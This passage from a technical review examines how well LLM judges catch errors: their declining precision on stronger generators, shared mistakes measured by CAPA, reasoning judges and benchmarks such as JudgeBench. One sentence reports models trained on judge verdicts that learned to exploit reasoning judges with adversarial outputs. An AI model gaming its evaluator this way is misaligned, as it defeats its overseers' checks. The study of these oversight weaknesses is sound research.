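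The arrangement can still save money. On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o alone was right 95.2% of the time, and the small Qwen3-4B alone was right 93.8% of the time. Qwen3-4B with GPT-4o as its judge reached 95.4%. GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) per problem when judging and 482 when generating answers.

A better judge helps least when the generator is strongest. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges. The difference between their gains shrank as the generators improved, and with a strong generator neither gained more than about 10 points at any level of difficulty. On language reasoning, each judge caught fewer than half of the strongest generator's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more of the correct answers.

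However, GPT-4o was a strong judge only compared with the others in this group. Qwen3-4B nearly matched it on the 181 problems, so GPT-4o probably had no advantage in mathematics over the strongest generators. The comparison doesn't show what a judge far more capable than the generator could do.

Drawing more samples doesn't get around a poor judge. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability of ending up with a correct answer when a system samples *N* answers to a problem and submits a random one of those the judge accepts. If *s* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, then

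success after N samples = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the probability that the judge accepts at least one answer. It approaches 1 as *N* grows, so success rises toward the judge's precision but cannot exceed it. If every problem is equally hard, the table's numbers imply that the stronger generator succeeds 80% of the time without a judge. With the judge and a single sample, it succeeds 72% of the time, because a rejected answer leaves nothing to submit. Success rises to 80.2% with two samples and reaches the judge's precision of 81.3% with four.

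Iyengar found the same loss when an LLM judged software patches written by an AI agent. With one attempt per task, requiring the judge's approval lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%. Real problems also differ in difficulty, which makes extra samples less useful than the formula with a single *p* suggests. Llama-3-8B solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 96% of them. The figure calculated from the measured solve rates is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

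### Choosing between two models' answers

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that judges comparing two answers favored those from capable models. The study used eight open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, both to solve mathematics problems and to judge pairs of solutions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to decide whether both solutions were correct, neither was, only the first was, or only the second was, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

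When exactly one of the two solutions was correct, the judges' accuracy closely followed the difference in ability between the two solvers (squared correlation above 0.78). Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy as a judge sometimes approached 100% when the correct solution came from the more capable model. When it came from the less capable model, the judges were often right less than 20% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

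Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges favour capable models even when those models are wrong. But a judge could also fail these cases by calling both solutions correct, and these judges were generally lenient. The four best recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both solutions were correct, and did worst when both were wrong. Judges may also compare a solution with their own answer, which will often be wrong on questions the stronger model gets wrong.

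The researchers suspect that writing style plays a part. Simple classifiers that used only word choice or grammatical patterns predicted 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts. This doesn't show that the judges relied on style, because weaker models write differently and also make more mistakes, so style is correlated with correctness.

A judge that favours the more capable model loses little accuracy on average, so this bias is easy to overlook. If one model is right 80% of the time, the other 40%, and their errors are independent, only the stronger model is right on 48% of questions, and only the weaker one on 8%. A judge that always chose the stronger model would be right on six out of seven of the questions that only one model gets right. But it would be useless for selection, since the chosen answers would be only as accurate as the stronger model's.

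In Stephan and colleagues' experiments, all the large judges chose more answers from the better model in every pair, so they ranked models reliably. But the answers they chose were hardly more accurate than the better model's answers alone. The average improvement was 0.3 points with Llama-3.1-70B as judge and 0.9 points with Qwen2.5-14B. For each of the four best judges, a majority vote among the two models' answers and the judge's own answer was on average at least as accurate as the judge's choice.

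### Subtle errors and shared errors

A judge can miss a strong model's errors because they are subtle, or because the judge would have made them too. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) treats these as separate causes of a high *f*. It studies cascades, in which a cheap model answers every question and a judge decides which questions to pass on to an expensive model. The cheap models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the questions were school word problems. The judge was always GPT-4o-mini, without the answer key.

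GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of the 14-billion-parameter version's. Acceptance rates for the three largest models were too close to tell apart. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to capability, because they changed only the model that generated the answers.

The experiment doesn't isolate that route as cleanly as they suggest. Each rate covers the generator's own wrong answers, so the larger models' errors come from harder problems, a difference that Zhou and colleagues' matching was designed to prevent. The larger Qwen models may also make mistakes more like those of the judge, GPT-4o-mini, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers even when they come from different companies.

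Better evidence for the capability route comes from checkers that aren't language models. Iyengar used the original tests for a set of short coding problems to check programs written by 17 models, and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs really worked. Among the wrong programs, 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o passed the original tests. Across the 17 models, this rate rose with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.97). A second set of coding problems gave nearly the same correlation, confirming a result that Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in 2024. Writing style can't affect the result of a fixed test, and the test shares no training data with the generator, so the likelier explanation is that stronger models' wrong programs are closer to being right and fail only in unusual cases.

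A judge that is much more capable than the generator catches most errors. Rajput and colleagues kept the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the generator and gave it harder competition problems. GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of its wrong answers, GPT-4.1 about 5% and GPT-5-mini about 9%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it also rejected about 15% of the correct ones. In a cascade, every rejection sends a question to the expensive model, so using this judge lost much of the saving. It still worked very well as a filter, since about 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 61% before judging.

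Neither this paper nor Iyengar's false-acceptance measurements include a generator from 2026, so it is still unclear whether the decline is as steep among current frontier models. The question matters most for these models because a much more capable judge may not exist.

### Errors that the judge's own figures hide

Any statistic that relies on a judge's verdicts leaves out the errors the judge misses. Rajput and colleagues showed this when they tried to improve a cheap model with the help of its judge, GPT-4o-mini. Each round, they trained the model on a stronger model's answers to the questions where GPT-4o-mini had rejected the cheap model's answer. They then measured the error rate of the answers that the cascade delivered, once with GPT-4o-mini and once with the answer key.

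The training made the model worse. The true error rate of the delivered answers was about 13% without training and ranged from 14% to 32% over the training rounds. GPT-4o-mini's estimate was already far too low at the start, and it stayed near 3% throughout. This was a single training run, and another might give different results, but the gap between the estimated and true rates is too large to be noise.

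Rajput and colleagues also argue that such a loop would leave errors behind even if it worked, because the cheap model gets direct correction only for the mistakes the judge catches. In a simulation, the share of delivered answers that were wrong fell from 33% to 25%, while the judge's estimate was about 5%. The improvement came from general learning that carried over to errors the judge couldn't detect. They haven't shown this outside the simulation, because none of their training runs improved the model.

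### Recalibrating the judge for each generator

Another possible explanation for the falling detection rate is that a stronger generator's answers, right and wrong, all look better to the judge. The judge would then be more lenient but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Iyengar tested this with 19 reward models, which give an answer a numerical score instead of a written verdict. Users accept answers that score above a threshold. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Iyengar then set the threshold separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 now accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers, which is what chance would produce. These reward models had given the stronger model's answers higher scores whether they were correct or wrong.

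The same could be true of judges that give verdicts. Suppose a judge gives each answer a hidden score and accepts it if the score is high enough, and that the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves with equal spread. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 32% of wrong ones, its balanced accuracy is 79%. Suppose a stronger generator's answers all score higher by the same amount, enough for the judge to accept 83% of the wrong ones. The judge will then accept 99.7% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy drops to 58%, although its scores separate correct from wrong answers as well as before.

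Zhou and colleagues' judges accepted nearly all correct answers from the strongest generators, so their results could reflect greater leniency as well as subtler errors. The primes example points to subtler errors, but both probably contribute. The difference matters because a stricter standard can correct leniency but can't make a judge notice errors it misses. Iyengar's test also covers only two generators from one model line and one set of mathematics problems.

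If a judge gives only verdicts, a user can't adjust its threshold but can ask for several verdicts and count them. Iyengar examined published verdicts by eight LLM judges on Llama-3.1-70B's answers, treating each request as a call to one of the eight at random. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raises precision only if the acceptance rate for correct answers grows by a larger factor than the rate for wrong ones.

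On mathematics, taking a majority vote of several verdicts didn't help. The acceptance rate rose from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, a factor of 1.026, and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, a factor of 1.052. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote makes such answers more likely to be accepted. On graduate-level science questions, a majority vote of nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%. This voting added 3.3 points to the system's success rate when it sampled 16 answers per question.

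Iyengar advises measuring the judge again whenever the generator changes. His method, SPLIT, starts with a pilot on problems with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 samples per problem. It uses the pilot to estimate the generators' and the judge's error rates, then chooses the generator, the number of samples, and the number of verdicts or the threshold. On problems outside the pilot, the best version of SPLIT for each setting came within 0.7 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest generator or always asking for more verdicts, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

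## What it adds when the judge reasons before its verdict

Reasoning before the verdict might help a judge notice errors it would otherwise miss. To measure the benefit, researchers need pairs of answers that differ only in correctness. Without such pairs, a judge could pick the right answer because it came from the better model or looked more polished.

### Pairs that differ only in correctness

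For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, and marked them against the answer key. They dropped every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each of the rest. Both answers in a pair come from the same model and have much the same style, so the judge can't use authorship or style to tell which is correct.

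Automatic marking sometimes rejects a correct answer because of its format. GPT-4o-mini therefore also marked the answers, and the researchers dropped any that the two methods disagreed on. The finished benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on university-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a pair counts as correct only if the judge never prefers the wrong answer and prefers the right one at least once. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as random guessing, which is right for a judge that picks an answer at random and keeps to it when the order changes. A judge that guessed separately each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the answer shown first would score zero.

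GPT-4o scored 50.9% when prompted only to pick the better answer, and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer and analyse both responses before choosing. With the second prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 75.4%. These models differ in more than whether they reason. The later o3-mini allows a cleaner comparison because users can set its reasoning effort. It scored 70.6% at low effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high.

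Tan and colleagues also had four of the non-reasoning models solve the questions themselves. The models ranked in the same order on solving as on judging, and for three of the four, the two scores were within two points of each other. The scores could differ more within a single subject, though. GPT-4o judged the mathematics pairs better than it solved the problems (75.0% against 58.9%), but it solved the programming problems better than it judged the pairs (73.8% against 59.5%).

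### One model with reasoning on and off

Subramanian ran GPT-5.6 as a judge with reasoning off and again at medium effort, using the same rubric both times. The judge returned only a verdict or score. For pairs, he combined the results from the two answer orders instead of requiring the judge to be right in both, so guessing scores about 50%.

| Test | What the judge must do | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
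|---|---|---|---|
| PPE best-of-16 | Pick a correct answer out of 16 | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| JudgeBench | Pick the correct answer out of two | 84.4% | 93.1% |
| RewardBench 2 | Pick the best answer out of four | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| LLMBar | Pick the answer that follows the instructions | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| LongRewardBench | Compare two answers to a very long prompt | 81.3% | 82.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Match people's ratings of helpfulness (rank correlation) | 0.431 | 0.432 |

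Reasoning helped most where the judge could work out a correct answer, and made almost no difference to how often it agreed with people about helpfulness. It also made verdicts depend less on the order of the answers, since swapping them changed 9.7% of GPT-5.6's JudgeBench verdicts with reasoning off and 1.4% with it on. Tan and colleagues' stricter scoring would therefore lower its score by at most 9.7 points with reasoning off and 1.4 points with it on.

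The PPE result depends on the scale the judge uses to score answers. In an earlier run, judges gave each of the 16 answers a mark from 1 to 6, and Opus 5.5 with reasoning picked a correct answer only 67.3% of the time. On average, between 10 and 15 of the 16 answers shared the top mark, depending on the judge, although fewer than half were correct. On a scale from 1 to 100, ties at the top were much rarer and Opus 5.5 reached 94.6%, so the judge could detect differences that the coarser scale had hidden.

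Much of the benefit of reasoning seems to be that it gives the judge its own answer to compare with the ones it is judging. Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which, like Kev-4B, output only probabilities, and they scored between 66.6% and 84.6% on JudgeBench. He then had GPT-5.6 solve each question and gave the decision models its short final answer. With that answer, 11 of the 14 scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, statistically level with the reasoning judges. The method worked less well for programming, where a solution has no single final answer to match. Kev-4B scored 79% on the programming pairs with a reference answer, while Opus 5.5 scored 98% without one.

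Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found a similar boundary when they compared Jev, another decision model, with GPT-6 Astra reasoning at low effort. Jev came within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, safety, and whether supplied evidence supports an answer, but trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. On 69 disputed JudgeBench items, human reviewers who didn't know which judge had given which verdict sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one. Jev and GPT-6 are different models, so the gap isn't due to reasoning alone.

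Jev cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgements and GPT-6 about $12, so Li and colleagues used Jev's verdict when it was confident and sent the other cases to GPT-6. On RewardBench, which has mostly easier pairs, sending 25% of cases to GPT-6 was enough to match its accuracy. On JudgeBench, they sent 65% and closed 94% of the accuracy gap between the two judges. A system can therefore avoid the cost of reasoning on most easy pairs, but not on most hard ones.

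### Small judges

Reasoning can make a small judge about as accurate as a much larger one that doesn't reason. In Subramanian's tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.6% on JudgeBench without reasoning and 84.0% with it, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning. He capped its thinking at 4,000 tokens and forced a verdict when it reached the cap, which happened on 63% of the JudgeBench pairs. The forced verdicts were nearly as accurate as the others (82.8% against 86.0%).

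In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, each with and without reasoning. The table gives their accuracy in both modes.

| Model size | Mathematics and code | Difficult chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 51.5% → 70.3% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 65.8% → 86.9% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% |
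| 4 billion | 77.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% |

All three models gained about 20 points on mathematics and code when they reasoned first. On difficult chat, larger models gained more, and the smallest stayed below chance even with reasoning. Judging safety depends more on applying a policy than on working something out, and a written rubric helped the largest model more on safety than reasoning did (95.3% against 87.7%).

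The scores on mathematics and code may be inflated. Tan and colleagues report that the best models score up to 97% on these RewardBench pairs, and suspect that developers have trained models on the underlying data. This matters less for the difference between the two settings, since both use the same model.

Averaged over RewardBench's four categories, reasoning added 10.5 points to the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy and took 1.8 times the computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points and took 8.2 times the computation. Combining three verdicts given without reasoning tripled the computation and added less than a point on mathematics and code. Reasoning increases delay by more than it increases computation, because a model reads a prompt in parallel but writes its reasoning one token at a time. In Subramanian's tests on a laptop, Qwen3.5-4B took a median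 of 117 seconds to reason and reach a verdict, while the equally large Kev-4B took 0.7 seconds to answer a request.

### Training a judge to reason

Developers can also train a judge to reason better, and its verdicts are easy to reward because the developers know which answer is correct. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge this way. They sampled answers to mathematics and logical reading questions from two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.3-70B, and formed about 10,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

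For each pair of answers, the judge writes 32 critiques, each ending in a verdict. It sees the correct answer first for 16 of them and second for the other 16. A critique earns 1 point for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, plus 0.5 for following the required format or minus 0.5 for breaking it. The reasoning itself earns no points. Training then makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

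The researchers' main change concerns the average. They compare each critique both with all 32 and with the 16 that saw the same order:

advantage = (R − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (R − mean of its 16) / (standard deviation of its 16),

where *R* is the critique's reward. Suppose a judge always chooses the first answer and always follows the format. Its 16 critiques with the correct answer first each earn 1.5, and the other 16 each earn 0.5. Within each order all the rewards are equal, so the second term is zero and ordinary training, which treats each order as a separate problem, would learn nothing from this pair. Across all 32, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the first term is +1 for one order and −1 for the other. The judge becomes less likely to choose the first answer when that answer is wrong.

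Xu and colleagues trained an existing judge, CompassJudger-7B. Like Tan and colleagues, they counted a pair as correct only if the judge got it right in both orders. Training raised the judge's JudgeBench score from 49.1% to 56.9%, and the share of pairs on which it gave the same verdict in both orders from 68.9% to 81.1%.

The judge's average accuracy when it sees each pair in only one order equals the strict score plus half the share of pairs on which its verdict changed. By those figures, it rose only from 64.7% to 66.3%. On *ReasoningJudgeBench*, a larger benchmark that Xu and colleagues built with Tan and colleagues' method, the strict score rose by 7.4 points and the single-order accuracy by 1.4. The training mostly made the judge more consistent, and only slightly improved its ability to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

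Copying another model's critiques worked worse. When Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B to imitate critiques by Llama-3.1-70B, its JudgeBench score fell to 42.9%. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, a reasoning judge was effective only if its training included the internal reasoning of a "gold-standard" model judge. The quality of the teacher may explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B is not a reasoning model and scored only 52.3% on JudgeBench.

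The same 2026 study used the judges' verdicts to train other models. Those trained with reasoning judges scored well with the gold-standard judge, while those trained with non-reasoning judges did not. But the successful models had learned to exploit the reasoning judges by writing adversarial outputs, which also earned high scores on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark for chat models.

### The same judges on weaker and stronger generators

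If stronger models' errors are harder to catch, the same judges should do worse on pairs of those models' answers. Xu and colleagues tested judges on PPE, whose pairs come from weaker models such as Llama-3-8B, and on two benchmarks with pairs from GPT-4o. The 1,483 pairs in ReasoningJudgeBench cover mathematics, multi-step reasoning, specialist knowledge and everyday reasoning. The table uses the strict scoring, so random guessing would score 25%.

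| Judge | PPE, all | JudgeBench, all | ReasoningJudgeBench, all | PPE, maths | JudgeBench, maths | ReasoningJudgeBench, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 72.9% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 94.9% | 92.9% | 90.4% |
| o3-mini | 70.6% | 76.3% | 65.1% | 94.6% | 85.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.9% | 74.9% | 58.5% | 93.5% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| CompassJudger-32B | 50.7% | 54.6% | 46.5% | 65.2% | 69.6% | 60.8% |
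| J4R (7B) | 49.1% | 56.9% | 45.0% | 64.4% | 71.4% | 61.2% |

Every judge in the table did better overall on JudgeBench's pairs from GPT-4o than on PPE's pairs from weaker models. The difference in subjects explains some of this gap. o1 scored 52.6% on PPE's basic Python problems and 92.9% on JudgeBench's contest programming, perhaps because the short Python tasks don't specify some details that the tests check.

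In mathematics alone, the three reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) did 2 to 9 points worse on GPT-4o's pairs. The other two did better on one GPT-4o benchmark and worse on the other. JudgeBench has only 56 mathematics pairs, so each pair counts for 1.8 points.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the generator's strength because the benchmarks also use different questions. Zhou and colleagues matched the problems and found a much clearer decline.

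### Old pairs and new judges

Opus 5.5's score of 94.7% on JudgeBench is weak evidence that it could reliably check a model as strong as itself, because the benchmark consists of questions at the edge of GPT-4o's ability and Opus 5.5 is far more capable than GPT-4o. Many of the questions are probably easy for current models, which can then reject the wrong answer because it differs from their own. The decision models' success when given a reference answer supports this explanation. The questions have also been public since 2024, so some may have entered newer models' training data.

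The 2024 results come closer to showing how well a judge checks its equal. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on pairs of its own answers. Tan and colleagues also built 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and Sonnet scored 44.8% on those and 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs. A judge's score on its own answers reflects both equal ability and shared mistakes.

The Claude-written pairs are still harder than GPT-4o's for some 2026 judges. Subramanian tested four strong decision models, which scored 73.7% to 78.3% on the Claude pairs and 81.1% to 84.6% on GPT-4o's. Some of this drop comes from the mix of subjects, since knowledge questions make up 57% of the Claude set and 44% of the GPT-4o set. Based on o3-mini's scores in each subject, the change in mix alone would lower its total from 80.9% to 78.0%. The rest is consistent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors being harder to spot.

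Subramanian didn't run the reasoning judges on the Claude set. Li and colleagues ran GPT-6 on a mixture of Claude and PPE pairs, where it beat Jev by 14 points. They had to pass 74% of the pairs on to GPT-6 to match it, so even these old pairs often require reasoning. Both studies used existing benchmarks rather than rebuilding JudgeBench with a current generator, although Tan and colleagues' method works with any questions that a program can mark.

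Programs can't mark some kinds of work, so *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tests judges on proofs that people have graded, without showing the judges a reference solution. *RankJudge* (2026) avoids human grading by having a model write a conversation with a specified flaw in a specified turn. A judge scores only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The 21 judges differed widely, and weaker ones tended to assign every flaw to the same type. But a deliberate flaw may be easier to find than a mistake that a strong model makes while trying to be right.

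Other 2026 work tests current judges on harder tasks. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studies how a fixed judge's errors depend on the version of the agent it judges. Its four judges, including GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5, read the full records of AI agents' attempts at software and customer-service tasks. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) uses the Hard2Verify benchmark to measure how well judges find faulty steps in written reasoning, with every judge at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 on balanced F1, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms, and the next best judge, Opus 4.6, scored 73.7. When Opus 4.6 reported a fault, it was right 81.7% of the time, but it found only 62.5% of the faults, even with long reasoning.

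## Shared mistakes between models and the bias they give a judge

Separating the effect of shared mistakes from that of the generator's ability requires a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. How often the models agree is not a suitable measure, because any two accurate models agree often, even if their errors are unrelated. For example, two models with unrelated errors are both right on 81% of questions (0.9 × 0.9) if each is 90% accurate, but on only 25% if each is 50% accurate.

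### Error consistency and its two flaws

Error consistency subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It counts two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on this share of questions:

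c_exp = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)·(1 − a₂).

With c_obs as the share on which they actually agree,

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

An error consistency of 0 means that two models agree as often as unrelated models would, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. If both models have 90% accuracy, the agreement expected from unrelated models (c_exp) is 82%, so an observed agreement of 91% gives an error consistency of 0.5.

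*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out two flaws in error consistency. It treats two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ, and it ignores how sure the models are. A language model gives every option a probability. If one model gives the first of two options 49% and another gives it 51%, their predictions are almost identical, but they count as choosing opposite answers. If one gives it 99% and the other 51%, they count as agreeing fully.

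### CAPA

Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), the measure that Goel and colleagues propose instead, keeps the form of the formula and changes both terms. Imagine that each model draws its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The observed agreement is the probability that the two draws match, averaged over all questions:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o)·p₂(o),

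where the sum runs over the options *o*, and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to an option.

For the chance term, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and *n* the number of options. Goel and colleagues assume that an unrelated model spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the wrong options, which gives

c_exp = p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)·(1 − p̄₂) / (n − 1)

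CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

If the number of options n varies between questions, the average of 1/(n − 1) over the questions replaces the single value. If only the chosen answers are available, each chosen option gets probability 1.

Suppose two models answer five questions with four options each. Both get the same three right and the other two wrong, so each has an accuracy of 0.6 and c_exp is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 3 = 0.413. The table compares three cases.

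| On the two questions both get wrong, the models choose | Error consistency | c_obs in CAPA | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same option both times | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| the same option once | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| different options both times | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.32 |

CAPA distinguishes the three cases. In the last row, however, it is well above zero even though the models never give the same wrong answer, because it also counts the models being right on the same questions. Tieman and Markou (2026) object to this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, arguing that what matters for safety is whether models fail together.

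An example from Goel and colleagues shows how using probabilities can lower the measured similarity between two models. On two questions with two options each, one model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and then 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and then 0.6. The first option is correct on the first question and wrong on the second. Both models choose the first option both times, so error consistency is 1. In CAPA, the observed agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on the first question and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 on the second, for an average of 0.61. Both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so c_exp is 0.505 and CAPA is 0.21.

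The first model would have a CAPA of only 0.49 when compared with an exact copy of itself, because two random draws from the same uncertain model often differ. CAPA therefore rises when models become more confident, even if their answers stay the same.

### Whether judges favour models that resemble them

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test nine judges on the answers of 39 models. The judges were open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Gemma and Mistral lines, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The test used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that still made sense without their answer options. Each model answered every question once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers were used to calculate the model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Each judge read the free-text answers without the options or the key, and accepted or rejected each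 one. The model's score from a judge was the share of its answers that the judge accepted.

For all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84 (0.90 in an appendix to the paper). Much of this correlation could come from real differences in quality, since better models should score higher and also resemble capable judges more. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how score and similarity are related after removing the part of each that accuracy predicts.

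The partial correlations ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B. All were statistically significant, though the 95% interval for the lowest ran from 0.03 to 0.60. At equal accuracy, a 0.1 increase in CAPA was associated with a score 4 to 12 points higher, depending on the judge. Scores generally depended more on similarity for the small judges and more on accuracy for the large ones.

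Goel's team calls this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge that only compares answers would produce the same pattern. The share of answers it accepts is c_obs, and rearranging the CAPA formula gives

share accepted = c_exp + CAPA·(1 − c_exp).

For generators of equal accuracy, c_exp is the same, so the score rises linearly with CAPA. Suppose a judge is right on 70% of four-option questions and two generators are each right on 50%. The judge accepts 40% of the answers from a generator with a CAPA of 0 and 60% of those from a generator with a CAPA of 0.33. This example expresses, in terms of similarity, the bias that Kim and colleagues simulated. The higher score comes partly from accepting more wrong answers and partly from rejecting fewer correct ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

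In the paper's most striking example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on multiple choice and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The example is weaker than it looks because Qwen2.5-7B's free-text answers may have been better than its 41% suggests. Most models did 5% to 10% worse in free text than in multiple choice, but the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models did unusually well in free text.

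The partial correlations have the same weakness, because they control for multiple-choice accuracy rather than the accuracy of the free-text answers the judge read. Goel and colleagues estimated free-text accuracy by majority vote of five judges that could see the answer key, but they didn't use it as the control. If Qwen models are both more similar to Qwen judges and better at free text than their multiple-choice scores imply, some of the apparent bias is a real difference in quality. This can't explain the whole effect, since Llama and Mistral judges also showed the bias, but it makes the size of the bias uncertain.

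The effect of similarity is also hard to separate from that of capability. Qwen2.5-72B recognised many of the wrong answers from weak models but accepted too many from strong ones. Goel and colleagues attribute this to similarity, since the stronger models were also more like the judge. Zhou and colleagues' explanation, that stronger models make subtler errors, fits these data equally well.

### Whether stronger models make more similar mistakes

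If more capable models also make more similar mistakes, the problem gets worse as models improve. Goel and colleagues tested whether they do, using published answers from 130 models to MMLU-Pro and to 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the others in its group, leaving out models from the same developer because those could be built on one another.

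Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests, in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most of the BIG-Bench tasks, which have at most 250 questions each. The trend also appeared with error consistency and with a version of CAPA that ignores probabilities, so growing confidence can't be its only cause. Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the models' full probability distributions without correcting for accuracy, was flat and noisy as accuracy rose.

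Question difficulty explains little of the trend, though strong models could look more similar if they failed only on hard questions and all models failed alike on those. Goel and colleagues grouped the questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was nearly the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise on the hardest questions.

A more serious problem is that the chance term is calculated as if unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over all wrong options. A capable model may rule out most of them and err only between the few plausible ones. Suppose two unrelated models are each right on 60% of ten-option questions and, when wrong, choose at random between the same two plausible wrong options. They match on half of their joint errors, while the formula puts chance agreement at one ninth. Their CAPA is 0.10, even though neither has influenced the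 other and they share no training data. Some of the trend could therefore come from strong models being better at eliminating bad options.

Tieman and Markou use a stricter baseline. For each pair of models and each question, they use the other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers would match, which accounts for tempting options. They then take the cases in which at least one of the pair is wrong, measure how often both give the same wrong answer, and subtract the baseline. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the corrected value averaged about 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Models therefore share more wrong answers than tempting options alone would explain. Tieman and Markou control for capability, so they don't show whether the excess grows as models improve.

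Multiple-choice tests can also make models' errors more similar when the models favor particular answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options and found that such a preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, beyond overall skill. The pattern depended on a single weak model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a marginal excess remained without that model. A letter preference is more likely to inflate the similarity of weak models than to make similarity rise with ability.

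### Frontier models and free text

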